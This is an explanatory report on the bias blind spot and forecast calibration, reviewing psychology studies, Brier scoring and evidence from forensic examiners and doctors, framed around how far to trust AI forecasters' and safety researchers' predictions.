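# Bias blind spots among AI forecasters and safety researchers judging their own calibration

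## What are the bias blind spot and calibration, and how are they measured?

The bias blind spot is the tendency to rate oneself as less subject to bias than other people. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives a 70% chance to each of many events will see about 70% of them occur. Both matter to the debate over how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance and how dangerous it will be, because much of that debate rests on predictions that nobody can check yet. How far to trust those predictions depends partly on how well the people making them know their own limits.

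The people this report covers fall into several overlapping groups. AI forecasters make predictions about AI in tournaments, on forecasting websites or in essays. Some are superforecasters, whom tournament organisers selected for their strong records on earlier questions. Many AI researchers who do not forecast regularly have answered surveys about when machines will reach various abilities. Safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing harm and must judge whether their own methods work. Risk teams at AI companies assess how dangerous their own company's models are. The basic measures of bias and calibration come mostly from studies of people outside these groups, such as American adults paid to take online surveys.

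A single forecast can contain three judgements, and one can be right while another is wrong. Suppose a researcher predicts that an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of next year, puts the chance at 90%, and adds that colleagues who disagree are swayed by their hopes or fears. The researcher has judged what will happen, how confident to be, and who is more biased. The system may pass the test even though 90% was far too high given the evidence available at the time. The 90% may be sound, in that nine in ten of the researcher's predictions at that level come true, even if the colleagues are no more biased than the researcher. And a researcher who is less biased than their colleagues can still be wrong about the test.

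*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) similarly distinguishes three errors that earlier research had called overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one actually did, as when a student who got three quiz questions right believes it was five. Overplacement is the mistaken belief that one did better than others. Overprecision is being too sure of an estimate. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores yet believe that they did worse than others, and on easy tasks the pattern reverses, so a measurement of one error can be a poor guide to another. The bias blind spot resembles overplacement, except that people compare their freedom from bias with that of others instead of comparing scores.

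### Measuring the blind spot

The usual measure is a 14-item questionnaire that Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues introduced in *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), built partly from questions Pronin, Lin and Ross used in experiments published in 2002. Each item describes a common tendency, where possible without the words "bias" or "error". Examples include the halo effect (judging attractive people to be nicer or more capable than they are) and the ostrich effect (avoiding news of possible losses). Respondents rate how much they show the tendency themselves, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much), and how much the average American does. The researchers subtract the self-rating from the rating of the average American on each item, then average the 14 differences. Someone who gives the average American a 6 and themselves a 4 on every item scores 2. Equal ratings give 0, and a negative score means that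 the person sees more bias in themselves than in others.

Among 661 American adults, the mean score was 1.48, and respondents on average rated others as more prone than themselves to all 14 biases. Using a fairly lenient statistical threshold, Scopelliti and colleagues classed 85.2% of them as showing the blind spot, and only one person clearly showed the reverse. The size of the gap depends on the bias. In an earlier sample of 172 people, respondents on average rated the average American 5.73 and themselves 3.60 for going along with what many others believe, but 5.20 and 4.35 for the ostrich effect. Scores were also fairly stable over a short time. When 83 people from that sample retook the questionnaire about eight days later, their two scores correlated at 0.80.

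Someone with a positive score may be right to claim less bias than the average American, since some people are less biased. The questionnaire doesn't test whether respondents commit the biases it describes, so evidence of error has to come from the group's scores. As Moore and Healy point out, most members of a group can be above its mean if the distribution is lopsided, but most cannot be above its median. When a large majority of a broad sample claim to be less biased than average, many of them are probably wrong, though the scores don't show which ones. This reasoning is weaker for a selected group. If a hundred professional forecasters all rated themselves less biased than the average American, all hundred could be right. A fairer test would ask them to compare themselves with one another.

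The introspection illusion partly explains the gap. People treat their own sense of being fair as evidence that they are unbiased, but judge others by their behaviour, which is all they can observe. For example, someone who wonders whether a speaker's good looks swayed their opinion searches their memory, finds no such thought, and concludes that the looks made no difference. Since many biases work outside awareness, even a sincere search is unlikely to find one.

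The bias blind spot probably has no strong link to overconfidence in general. In a group of 100 people, Scopelliti and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.06 between the blind spot score and a test of how well people recognise the extent of their own knowledge, though a sample that small could miss a modest link. Researchers disagree about whether the various forms of overconfidence go together. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2026) reports that overestimation, overplacement and overprecision share a common core that is stable over time. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, a joint test on 942 American adults by two research teams on opposite sides of the question, also favoured the idea of a trait. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) found mixed evidence when comparing people across tasks, occasions and ways of measuring.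 For now, a researcher's blind spot score can't replace a record of their forecasts.

### Measuring calibration

To measure calibration, an analyst compares forecasts stated as probabilities with what happened. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins, such as 80% to 100%, and calculates the share of events in each bin that occurred. Plotting those shares against the stated probabilities gives a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's curve follows the diagonal, where the shares equal the stated probabilities.

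*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts from the US Weather Bureau. It rained 7% of the time when the stated chance was below 20%, and only half the time when the stated chance was 80% or more. The forecasters could tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but they expected too much rain. A different fault, over-extremity, is stating probabilities too close to 0% and 100%. For example, events given a 95% chance might happen 75% of the time, and events given a 5% chance might happen 25% of the time. Forecasters who expect too much rain should lower their probabilities, while over-extreme forecasters should move theirs toward 50%. Recalibration means making such adjustments by a rule based on the forecaster's past record.

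Forecasters often predict a date or a quantity by giving a range. For example, a 90% interval for the year in which AI systems reach some milestone should contain the true year nine times out of ten. Overprecise forecasters give ranges that are too narrow. Moore and Healy report that when researchers ask people for 90% intervals around facts such as the length of the Nile, the intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. Some ways of asking reduce this error, but they do not make the ranges too wide.

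The Brier score puts a single number on a set of forecasts. For each forecast, take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square it. The score is the average of these squares. Lower is better: perfect foresight scores 0, and someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1. (Brier himself counted both the event and its absence, so his scale ran from 0 to 2 and his figures are twice the modern ones.)

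If a forecaster says 90% ten times and seven of the events happen, each of the seven adds (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01 and each of the three misses adds (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81. The total is 2.50, which divided by ten gives a score of 0.25. Had the forecaster said 70% each time, the seven would have added 0.09 each and the three 0.49 each, for a score of 0.21. The forecaster was right that these events were more likely than not, but was so overconfident that saying 50% every time would have earned the same score of 0.25.

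The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a share *f* of the events happen and the forecaster always states *p*, the Brier score is

*f*(1 − *f*) + (*p* − *f*)².

In the example, that is 0.21 + 0.04. The 0.21 comes from the uncertainty of the events, which this forecaster could not tell apart. The 0.04 comes from miscalibration and disappears only when *p* equals *f*. For the same reason, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

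### Why a calibrated forecast can be uninformative

A base rate is how often something happens in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Someone who always forecasts the base rate can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about any particular case. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, since exactly one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. One of the five front-runners is elected, which is 20% rather than the forecast 10%, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated despite being far more useful. The informed forecaster does get the better Brier score, about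 0.0085 compared with 0.0099, where lower is better.

The 1% forecaster lacks resolution, the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not. Calibration can improve without better resolution. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely images of white blood cells were to show a cancerous type. Some of them practised with an AI system whose stated probabilities were unusually cautious. When later tested without it, they gave less extreme answers and their calibration error fell by about a third, but they improved no more than the other participants at telling the cells apart.

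Brier scores depend heavily on the questions. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate will average 0.25 on events with even odds and 0.0475 on events with a 5% chance. Two people's scores are therefore comparable only if they answered the same questions, or at least questions of similar difficulty.

### How many forecasts a record needs

Ten forecasts are too few to show that someone is overconfident. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 90% ten times will see seven or fewer come true about 7% of the time. With 100 independent forecasts, the chance of 70 or fewer coming true is below one in a million. Estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 or more judgements, according to *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, and comparing two people can take more. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world*, a Metaculus Journal article by an employee of the forecasting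 platform, describes simulated contests between a perfect forecaster and less accurate ones. With 100 questions, a standard statistical test detected a fairly large difference in skill less than half the time. In a 50-question tournament, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

The simulation treats every question as independent, but the answers to real questions often share a cause. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in September 2024 who faces a batch of questions about the following year, many of which depend on the coming US presidential election. If the forecaster assumed one winner, they would do very well or very badly on the whole batch, and dozens of answers would amount to little more than one guess. Questions about AI progress can be linked in the same way. The problem also affects tests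 of AI forecasting models. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that treating questions as independent may make their comparisons look more certain than they are, though they expect their wide range of topics to limit this effect.

Long-range questions are harder to score fairly. A question such as whether AI will reach some milestone before 2040 can be resolved early only if the answer is yes, because a no can't be confirmed until 2040. Scores based on the questions resolved so far will therefore include too many early arrivals, and forecasters who habitually predict early arrival will look better than they should.

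The timing of rewards may affect forecasts. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) studies forecasters who prefer earlier rewards and who receive their score as soon as the event occurs. For example, an event might have a true chance of 50%, made up of a 20% chance that it happens early and a 30% chance that it happens late. A forecaster who values an early reward 1.5 times as much as a late one would do best under the Brier score by reporting about 55%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this effect in data from a Metaculus tournament. They conclude that existing forecasts of events with no fixed date, including technological breakthroughs, probably overstate the chance of early occurrence. A calibration curve would reveal such an error, but not whether it came from what the forecasters believed or from what they chose to report.

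## Do people see bias in others but not in themselves?

On average, people rate themselves as less prone to bias than other people, and this result has held up in samples many times larger than those in the first studies. Psychologists are less sure why it happens. Part of the gap may come from how the questions are worded. A gap in one person's ratings is also poor evidence that the person is biased.

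### The original studies

*The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) begins with three surveys. In the first, 24 Stanford students in a psychology class on conflict read short descriptions of eight biases. One was the self-serving tendency to take credit for success and blame failure on circumstances. Another was reactive devaluation, or thinking less of a proposal because the other side in a negotiation made it. The students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each bias, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (strongly). They rated themselves lower on all eight, with an average of 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American.

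Stanford students may well reason better than the average American, so the researchers asked the next year's class of 30 to compare themselves with their average classmate. The gap shrank from 1.44 points to 0.80 and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. The survey also covered three failings that people usually notice in themselves: procrastination, fear of public speaking and the planning fallacy (underestimating how long a task will take). The students rated themselves slightly worse than their classmates on these three, but the difference could be due to chance.

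In the third survey, 76 travellers waiting at San Francisco airport compared themselves with the average traveller there that day. The researchers had extended the list to 16 biases, and six psychology students had judged how aware people eventually become of each one. The travellers rated themselves about half a point less biased than average, on a 9-point scale, for the eight biases that people seldom notice, but claimed almost no advantage for the eight that people tend to notice.

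Pronin and colleagues then tested whether people would admit to a bias they had just shown. They asked 91 Stanford students to rate themselves against the average Stanford student on six traits, such as dependability and selfishness. Of these, 79 (87%) rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told the students that 70% to 80% of people consistently rate themselves better than average on qualities they value, and asked how the most accurate and objective measures available would rate them. Of the 79, 24% said such measures would rate them less favorably, 63% stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest.

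Some of the students who stood by their self-ratings were probably right. Pronin and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that about half of the 91 students (46) were better than average. Sixty of the 79 denied any bias in their own favour, so on that assumption at least 14 of them were wrong, though we can't tell which ones.

In the last study, 20 pairs of students took a supposed test of social intelligence, in which they matched photographs with self-descriptions. The experimenter then randomly gave one member of each pair a high score and the other a low score. In 15 pairs, the high scorer thought the test more valid than the low scorer did. The researchers described the tendency to favour tests on which one does well and showed partners each other's scores and opinions. They then asked how much each person's score had influenced their view of the test. On a 7-point scale, the students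 in these 15 pairs rated the influence at 4.30 for their partner and 3.57 for themselves.

Most of that difference came from the high scorers, who rated the influence on themselves at 3.67 and on their partners at 5.00. Low scorers gave nearly equal ratings, 3.40 and 3.60. The high scorers attributed the low scorers' criticism to disappointment. Disappointment may have prompted it, but the criticism was still correct, because the scores were meaningless. Pronin and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the study's design, which is that everyone judged a partner with the opposite result. The high scorers may have seen bias in their partners because their partners were other people, or because their partners disagreed with them.

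### The introspection illusion

The airport result fits the introspection illusion, because people who look inward can find only the biases they are able to notice. According to the theory, people also give little weight to what others say they find when they introspect.

Pronin and Kugler tested this idea in *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior* (2007), and Pronin's chapter *The Introspection Illusion* (2009) describes the experiments in detail. In one, people took a social intelligence test, all received low scores, and then thought aloud about whether the test was valid. Observers saw each test-taker's score and verdict on the test, and half of them also heard the recorded thoughts. Observers saw more bias in test-takers who gave harsher verdicts (a correlation of 0.48), but test-takers' ratings of their own bias were only weakly correlated with their harshness (0.17). Observers who heard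 the recordings still saw more bias than the test-takers did, so a lack of access to other people's thoughts can't be the whole explanation. An experiment in which people rated their own traits gave similar correlations, 0.34 for observers and 0.09 for the people themselves. With only 27 test-takers and 32 people rating their traits, chance could account for the gap between the correlations in either experiment alone.

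Pronin and Kugler also found that people define bias differently for themselves than for others. Students read about situations such as a roulette wheel landing on red four times in a row, and chose whether being biased would mean thinking that black was due or placing an unusually large bet on black. When the description put the student at the table, 68% chose the thought, compared with 42% when it put someone called Linda there.

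In a voting experiment also described in Pronin's chapter, people who were demonstrably biased relied on their thoughts in the same way. Californian students read about ballot initiatives that the researchers had randomly linked to the Democrats or the Republicans. The party labels strongly influenced their votes, but the students rated that influence lower than observers did. Those who had consciously thought about their party's position were more willing to admit its influence. The others apparently took the absence of such thoughts as a sign of independence.

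Another experiment changed what people would find when they looked inward. Students at a selective American university read about a supposed plan to cut the admission scores of applicants from the north-eastern states by 20%. Nearly everyone opposed it, but the researchers expected it to irritate only north-easterners. The questionnaire was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the colour had been annoying people. North-easterners who heard this could blame the paper for their irritation, and they rated their own bias lower than other north-easterners rated theirs. The remark made no difference to the ratings of students from elsewhere. The effect only just reached statistical significance, but it is better evidence of cause than the correlations are, because the experimenters controlled who heard the remark. Pronin and Kugler also provide better evidence of cause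 with their finding that the gap in ratings disappeared among students who had just read about the limits of introspection, though a change in ratings need not mean less bias.

If introspection matters, people should admit to bias in general more readily than in a judgement they have just made, because they can search only the fresh judgement for signs of bias. Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross found this pattern among 99 Cornell students in *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot* (2005). Some students predicted events in their own lives, such as getting lung cancer or owning a home, and some looked at another student's predictions. The rest considered predictions that they or an average student might make. Students saw the least wishful thinking in predictions they had just made. They also treated unusual predictions as a sign of bias in another student (a correlation of 0.45) but not in themselves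 (−0.01). By the same logic, a forecaster might admit to being an optimist but deny that optimism had affected this week's forecast.

A larger and more recent test gave the theory weaker support. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 404 North American adults how they had judged their own and others' biases. Pronin and Kugler's participants had reported relying mainly on introspection for themselves and on general behaviour for others. Mandel and colleagues' participants reported relying more on behaviour in both cases, though by a smaller margin when judging themselves. People who favoured introspection more for themselves than for others did have larger blind spots, but this accounted for only about 1% of the variation in blind spot size.

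Both results depend on people's reports of their own methods. If people have poor insight into what sways their judgements, they may also have poor insight into how they look for bias. The purple-paper experiment avoids this problem because the researchers inferred people's methods from their answers. Introspection probably contributes to the gap, but nobody has a good estimate of how much.

### Naive realism

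In *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*, Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) explain how naive realism, the belief that one sees things as they are, can lead people to accuse others of bias. Someone who thinks their view reflects the facts will expect other reasonable people with the same information to share it. If a colleague has heard the same facts and still disagrees, they will conclude that something about the colleague, such as self-interest or ideology, explains the disagreement.

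On this account, people should see more bias in those who disagree with them more. Pronin (2006), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, describes two studies of American students consistent with this. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, students saw more bias in fellow students whose views on how to respond to terrorism were further from their own. Students who disagreed with the president's decision to invade Iraq also thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with it did. The introspection illusion doesn't easily explain these results, because people can't observe the thoughts of those who agree with them either.

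Ehrlinger and colleagues found a similar double standard about personal stakes. After violence broke out between Israelis and Palestinians in the autumn of 2000, they approached 68 people at campus events about the Middle East. They asked Jewish, Arab and Muslim students whether a personal connection to the conflict gives someone insight into it or biases their view. Each side thought the other's connection was more biasing than its own. Arab and Muslim students thought theirs gave them insight, while Jewish students rated theirs about midway between illuminating and biasing.

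The double standard also appears when people judge someone else on their own side. Students imagined a member of a panel on affirmative action in admissions and marked on a 16-centimetre line whether that person's ethnicity would help or hinder them in seeing the issues clearly. Minority students placed a fellow minority student 2.86 centimetres to the helpful side of the midpoint and a white student 2.40 centimetres to the hindering side. White students also favoured their own group, but by a smaller margin. Athletes on the university's official teams and those who played only in campus leagues showed the same pattern when the issue was who should use a new weight room. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that people use their own feelings as a guide to what others on their side feel, though loyalty to one's group would produce the same result.

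In both studies, the scale forced people to choose between insight and bias. A stake in an issue can bring both, as Ehrlinger and colleagues acknowledge. A diabetic's father may know more about the disease than most politicians do and also overrate the case for funding research. Both sides may have been right to claim some insight, but they can't both have been right that the other side's connection to the issue was more biasing.

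### Later samples and replications

In *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (2021), Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues repeated the 2002 survey of classmates with 969 people in Hong Kong and the United States, after registering their plans in advance. The average gap across their three samples was 1.00 standard deviation (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.33), compared with 0.86 in the original survey. An average gap of 1 standard deviation is as large as the typical variation in gaps from person to person.

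In two experiments with 1,057 adults, Mandel and colleagues found a gap for all 18 biases they examined. They report average effects of 0.45 and 0.40, but the table lists 0.54 and 0.44 because it uses Chandrashekar and colleagues' formula. The last two rows of the table use 7-point scales, and the others use 9-point scales.

| Sample | Compared with | Self | Others | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
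| Pronin and colleagues, 24 students | Average American | 5.31 | 6.75 | 1.70 |
| Pronin and colleagues, 30 students | Average classmate | 5.05 | 5.85 | 0.86 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, 45 students | Average student at their university | 5.60 | 6.35 | 0.68 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, 303 adults | Others | 4.64 | 5.78 | 0.93 |
| Chandrashekar and colleagues, 621 adults | Average American | 4.69 | 6.48 | 1.29 |
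| Mandel and colleagues, 653 adults | Average survey respondent | 4.20 | 4.73 | 0.54 |
| Mandel and colleagues, 404 adults | Average survey respondent | 4.36 | 4.84 | 0.44 |

People always rated themselves as less biased than others, but the size of the gap varied widely. It tends to be smaller when people compare themselves with a group they belong to than when they think of the average American. The gap was 1.29 standard deviations among the 621 adults whom Chandrashekar and colleagues asked about the average American, and 0.54 among the 653 whom Mandel and colleagues asked about the average survey respondent. These two samples also answered different questions on different scales, so the comparison group may not explain all of the difference. Still, anyone who quotes a figure for the size of the blind spot needs to say whom people were comparing themselves with.

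The replications cover some of the original findings better than others. Chandrashekar and colleagues confirmed that most people deny having flattered themselves even after reading about the better-than-average effect. Their figure of 82% among American adults isn't comparable with the 76% from 2002, because it is a share of everyone in the sample, including people who hadn't rated themselves above average. They didn't repeat the study of paired test scores. Mandel and colleagues knew of no earlier replication of Pronin and Kugler's finding about how people look for bias, and their own attempt only partly succeeded.

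### Other explanations for the gap

People may claim to be less biased than others simply because bias is bad, just as they claim to be kinder than average. The airport survey gives this some support. Travellers claimed a bigger advantage over others on biases that reflected worse on a person (correlation 0.70). Their claimed advantage was more weakly correlated with how noticeable the bias was (−0.42), and that correlation was not statistically significant. The biases that people notice least were also mostly the ones that reflect worst on them, so Pronin and colleagues couldn't separate the two influences.

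The replications strengthened the case for self-enhancement. Unlike the original students, the participants in Chandrashekar and colleagues' studies also claimed to procrastinate less than others and to have fewer of the other ordinary failings, by a gap of 0.34 standard deviations. People know when they procrastinate, so the introspection illusion doesn't explain this gap. But the gap was larger for biases than for failings, and a wish to look good doesn't explain why a remark about purple paper would change people's view of their own bias. Self-enhancement probably explains part of the blind spot, and Pronin lists it as one of three sources, alongside introspection and naive realism.

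Mandel and colleagues raise a different objection, that the wording of the questions may lead people to rate others as more biased than themselves. A typical item begins with a statement that psychologists have found some tendency in people generally. People who then give the average person a high rating are repeating what they just read, but they can't infer anything definite about themselves from the statement. As this explanation predicts, 74% of the first sample gave others an average rating above the midpoint of the scale, while only half rated themselves above it. Ratings of others also varied less than self-ratings.

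Neither pattern rules out a real blind spot, which would also lead people to rate others higher. Individuals also probably differ from one another more than their opinions of an average person do. Mandel and colleagues did not directly test whether changing the wording would change the gap. They do point to a 2002 result that the introspection illusion doesn't predict. Students in the first Stanford survey rated one of their parents about as low as themselves, even though they couldn't look into the parent's mind. Pronin and colleagues attributed this to reluctance to criticise a family member.

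The wording can't explain the whole gap, though. In the two later 2002 surveys, the descriptions referred to what "some people" do instead of what people do, and the gap remained. Chandrashekar and colleagues asked about biases and ordinary failings in the same way and still found a larger gap for biases. In the study of paired test scores, students judged what one specific partner had said.

In their second experiment, Mandel and colleagues tested whether people who claim to be less biased than others really are, using six of the biases that participants had rated. For five of them, people with larger blind spots, meaning those who claimed a bigger advantage over others, were no less biased. The exception was the halo effect, where they did show less bias. People with higher cognitive ability also had slightly larger blind spots, but lower susceptibility to the biases didn't explain the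 link. The experiment gives little reason to believe people's claims to be less biased, though it could have missed modest links because the tests were brief and each person saw only one of the two versions that the researchers compared.

### What a rating gap says about one person

Suppose a forecaster rates their own tendency to wishful thinking at 3 out of 7 and their rivals' at 5. Both ratings may be accurate. If they aren't, the forecaster may be underestimating their own tendency or overestimating their rivals', and we can't tell which from the 2-point gap alone.

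People can misjudge either themselves or their peers. In one experiment that Pronin, Gilovich and Ross describe, students predicted how much they and their peers would give to a campus charity. They were roughly right about their peers but overestimated their own giving. In another, which Pronin describes, payment didn't affect students' willingness to give blood, yet they assumed it would affect their peers' willingness. They were right about themselves but too cynical about their peers. Someone could also give themselves and their rivals the same rating and be wrong about both, so a rating gap of zero doesn't prove self-knowledge.

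Showing that a particular person is biased usually takes more than one of their judgements. The evidence might be that their opinion of a proposal depends on who made it, or that their forecasts keep missing in the same direction. Researchers detect anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, by giving different numbers to different groups and comparing the average answers. The comparison can reveal bias in a group, but it doesn't identify who was swayed.

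A person's denial that they are biased is weak evidence, because someone with a bias they can't notice would deny it just as sincerely. An opponent's accusation is also weak evidence, because people readily see bias in those who disagree with them. For a forecaster, a long record of scored predictions is better evidence than either.

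## Does intelligence or expertise protect against the blind spot?

Few people have a long record of scored predictions, so readers often judge a forecast by the forecaster's intelligence or professional standing. Neither seems to protect against the bias blind spot. More intelligent people rate themselves as less biased than others by about as much as anyone else does, and in some samples by slightly more. Forensic examiners, doctors and scientists tend to think better of their own judgement or conduct than of their colleagues'.

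### Cognitive ability

The first surveys of the blind spot mostly covered social biases, such as taking credit for success. In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012) studied errors of reasoning instead, including outcome bias (judging a decision by how it turned out) and base-rate neglect (ignoring how common something is). In one sample, 482 students read descriptions of seven biases and rated how prone they and other students were to each.

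The researchers compared the students' blind spots with four measures of what they called cognitive sophistication. The students reported their scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. They also completed two questionnaires, one on how much they enjoyed hard thinking and one on how willing they were to consider evidence against their own views. Of the 28 correlations between these measures and the seven blind spots, 24 were positive and 17 were statistically significant. Higher scorers thus tended to have slightly larger blind spots.

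West and colleagues also tested whether people committed the biases, and those with smaller blind spots made about as many errors as those with larger ones. For example, the size of someone's blind spot for anchoring did not predict how far an irrelevant number shifted their estimates. Someone who admits to being as biased as everyone else is therefore not necessarily a better reasoner.

An article in *The New Yorker* about this work suggested that clever people are more prone to cognitive biases. *the new yorker article on cognitive biases*, a 2012 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that West and colleagues had written nearly the opposite. In most earlier research, people with higher cognitive ability had shown less bias. The blind spot was unusual because ability did not reduce it.

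Later studies differ on whether ability affects the size of the blind spot. In the table below, a positive correlation means people who scored higher had larger blind spots.

| Study | Measure | People | Correlation with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopelliti and colleagues | SAT mathematics score, as reported | 248 | −0.13 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | SAT verbal score, as reported | 248 | 0.10 |
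| Scopelliti and colleagues | Cognitive reflection, 12 questions | 101 | −0.23 |
| Scopelliti and colleagues | Enjoyment of hard thinking | 260 | 0.16 |
| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | Cognitive ability test | 653 | 0.20 |
| Mandel and colleagues, first experiment | Openness to opposing evidence | 653 | 0.16 |
| Mandel and colleagues, second experiment | Cognitive ability test | 404 | 0.20 |
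| Mandel and colleagues, second experiment | Openness to opposing evidence | 404 | 0.19 |

All of these correlations are small, and the one for verbal scores could easily be due to chance. Scopelliti and colleagues also found that more educated people tended to have smaller blind spots, but their figures imply that education accounted for less than 2% of the differences between people.

The two teams' results are hard to reconcile, but how they measured ability may matter more than which biases they asked about. Mandel and colleagues suspected that the kind of bias mattered, because West and colleagues had asked about errors of reasoning and Scopelliti and colleagues mostly about social biases. But when they used Scopelliti and colleagues' 14 items in their first experiment, they still found a positive correlation between ability and the blind spot. To measure ability, Scopelliti and colleagues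 asked people for their SAT scores. Fewer than half of those asked gave them, and some may have misremembered or exaggerated their scores. Mandel and colleagues instead gave their participants reasoning problems, such as completing a number series.

Even the two experiments by Mandel and colleagues agree less than their matching correlations suggest. A blind spot score can rise because people rate themselves as less biased or others as more biased. In the first experiment, more able people rated themselves as less biased (a correlation of −0.17) but rated others about the same as everyone else did. In the second, more able people rated others as more biased (0.20) but did not rate themselves differently. If ability had one consistent effect on how people see their own biases, the same rating should have changed in both experiments.

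More able people have some grounds for claiming less bias. In the second experiment, they were less affected by anchoring, outcome bias and belief bias, which is accepting an argument because its conclusion is believable. Ability made no detectable difference to the other three biases tested, including the halo effect. But their better performance on the first three did not explain their slightly larger blind spots.

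Intelligence offers particularly little protection against myside bias, the habit of finding, testing and weighing evidence in ways that favour one's existing opinions. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviews research using many different methods and concludes that the size of this bias has very little relation to intelligence. When a long-running dispute has clever advocates on both sides, their intelligence may help them avoid errors in arithmetic or logic, but it gives little assurance that they weigh the other side's evidence fairly.

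### Skill at making decisions

Intelligence tests leave out much of what makes someone good at decisions, so Scopelliti and colleagues also looked at decision-making skill. They considered three possibilities. Poor decision-makers might have the largest blind spots, if they are the least aware of their biases. Good decision-makers might have the largest, if people who claim to be less biased are right. Or decision-making skill and blind spot size might be unrelated.

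In one study, 100 American adults completed six sets of problems that measured decision-making skill. One set tested whether people would abandon a failing plan after spending money on it, and another tested whether their choices changed when the same options were described differently. Correlations between the blind spot and the six scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.14, and none was statistically significant. This favours the view that the blind spot is unrelated to decision-making skill, but a sample of 100 would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about half the time. The result rules out a strong link in either direction, but not a weak one.

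The blind spot did predict how people treated advice. In another experiment, 178 adults estimated the weights of 30 household objects from photographs and dimensions. After each estimate, they saw what they believed was another participant's guess and could revise their own. People with larger blind spots moved less towards the other guess. That would be sensible if their first estimates were better, but there was no evidence in the other results that people with large blind spots are better judges. A blind spot may therefore harm forecasters less by worsening their first forecasts than by keeping them from learning from colleagues who disagree.

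In a further experiment with 156 adults, people with larger blind spots rated themselves further above others at easy tasks, such as using a computer mouse, but further below others at hard ones, such as juggling. This suggests that they do not simply think highly of themselves. Scopelliti and colleagues concluded that they judge themselves by their own experience of a task and forget that others find it just as easy or hard. Experts might be especially prone to this mistake when comparing themselves with fellow experts, since much of their work has become easy for all of them, but the experiment did not test experts.

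### Forensic examiners

Professional training might protect against the blind spot even though general ability does not, because professionals know their own field's typical errors. Forensic examiners are a useful test because they compare evidence such as fingerprints or handwriting, and knowing that the police already have a suspect could sway their conclusions.

Kukucka, Kassin and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive bias and blindness*, surveyed 403 forensic examiners in 21 countries. About 70% saw cognitive bias as a cause for concern in forensic science as a whole. About half saw it as a concern in their own speciality, and only about a quarter believed it influenced their own judgements.

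These answers do not strictly contradict each other. If a quarter of examiners were biased, everyone would have reason to worry about the field, and the other three quarters would be right to exempt themselves. Examiners might also all have been thinking of the same few weak specialities. To find out how many were wrong about themselves, researchers would have to give examiners the same evidence with different background information and see whose conclusions changed. The survey does show that most examiners can see bias as a serious problem in their profession without thinking it affects their own casework.

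### Doctors and drug companies

The same issue arises in doctors' dealings with drug companies, where money is involved. Steinman, Shlipak and McPhee (2001), in *Of Principles and Pens*, surveyed 105 internal medicine trainees at an American university. While 61% said that industry promotions and contacts did not influence their own prescribing, only 16% thought other doctors were similarly unaffected. Unless these trainees were unusually resistant, many must have underestimated the industry's influence on themselves or overestimated its influence on other doctors.

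The pattern extends beyond one hospital. *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, a 2017 systematic review, reports that doctors in most studies did not believe that meetings with sales representatives affected their prescribing, and that they considered their colleagues more susceptible. The review also reports a strong correlation between the amount of gifts doctors received and their belief that the meetings did not influence them. Gifts may lead doctors to insist on their independence, or doctors who feel immune may see no harm in accepting more.

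The public is more likely than doctors to think that drug companies' gifts and information influence doctors. *Public perceptions of physician-pharmaceutical industry relationships and trust in physicians* (2023) compares the views of 1,636 doctors and 1,000 members of the public. Among the public, 56.2% thought restaurant meals paid for by drug companies were influential, compared with 10.5% of doctors. The figures were 53.5% and 14.1% for information from sales representatives, and 14.8% and 2.1% for branded stationery. This gap alone does not show who is right, because doctors know more about how they choose drugs, but the public has less reason to defend those choices.

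Prescription records provide a better test, because they show what doctors did. *Contact between Doctors and the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2014), a small preliminary study of German doctors, compared such records with doctors' answers to a questionnaire. It found no detectable association between what doctors prescribed and either how much they felt sales representatives influenced them or how many visits they reported. Their prescribing did differ according to whether they accepted office stationery, attended company-sponsored courses, or believed that the representatives gave them adequate and accurate information.

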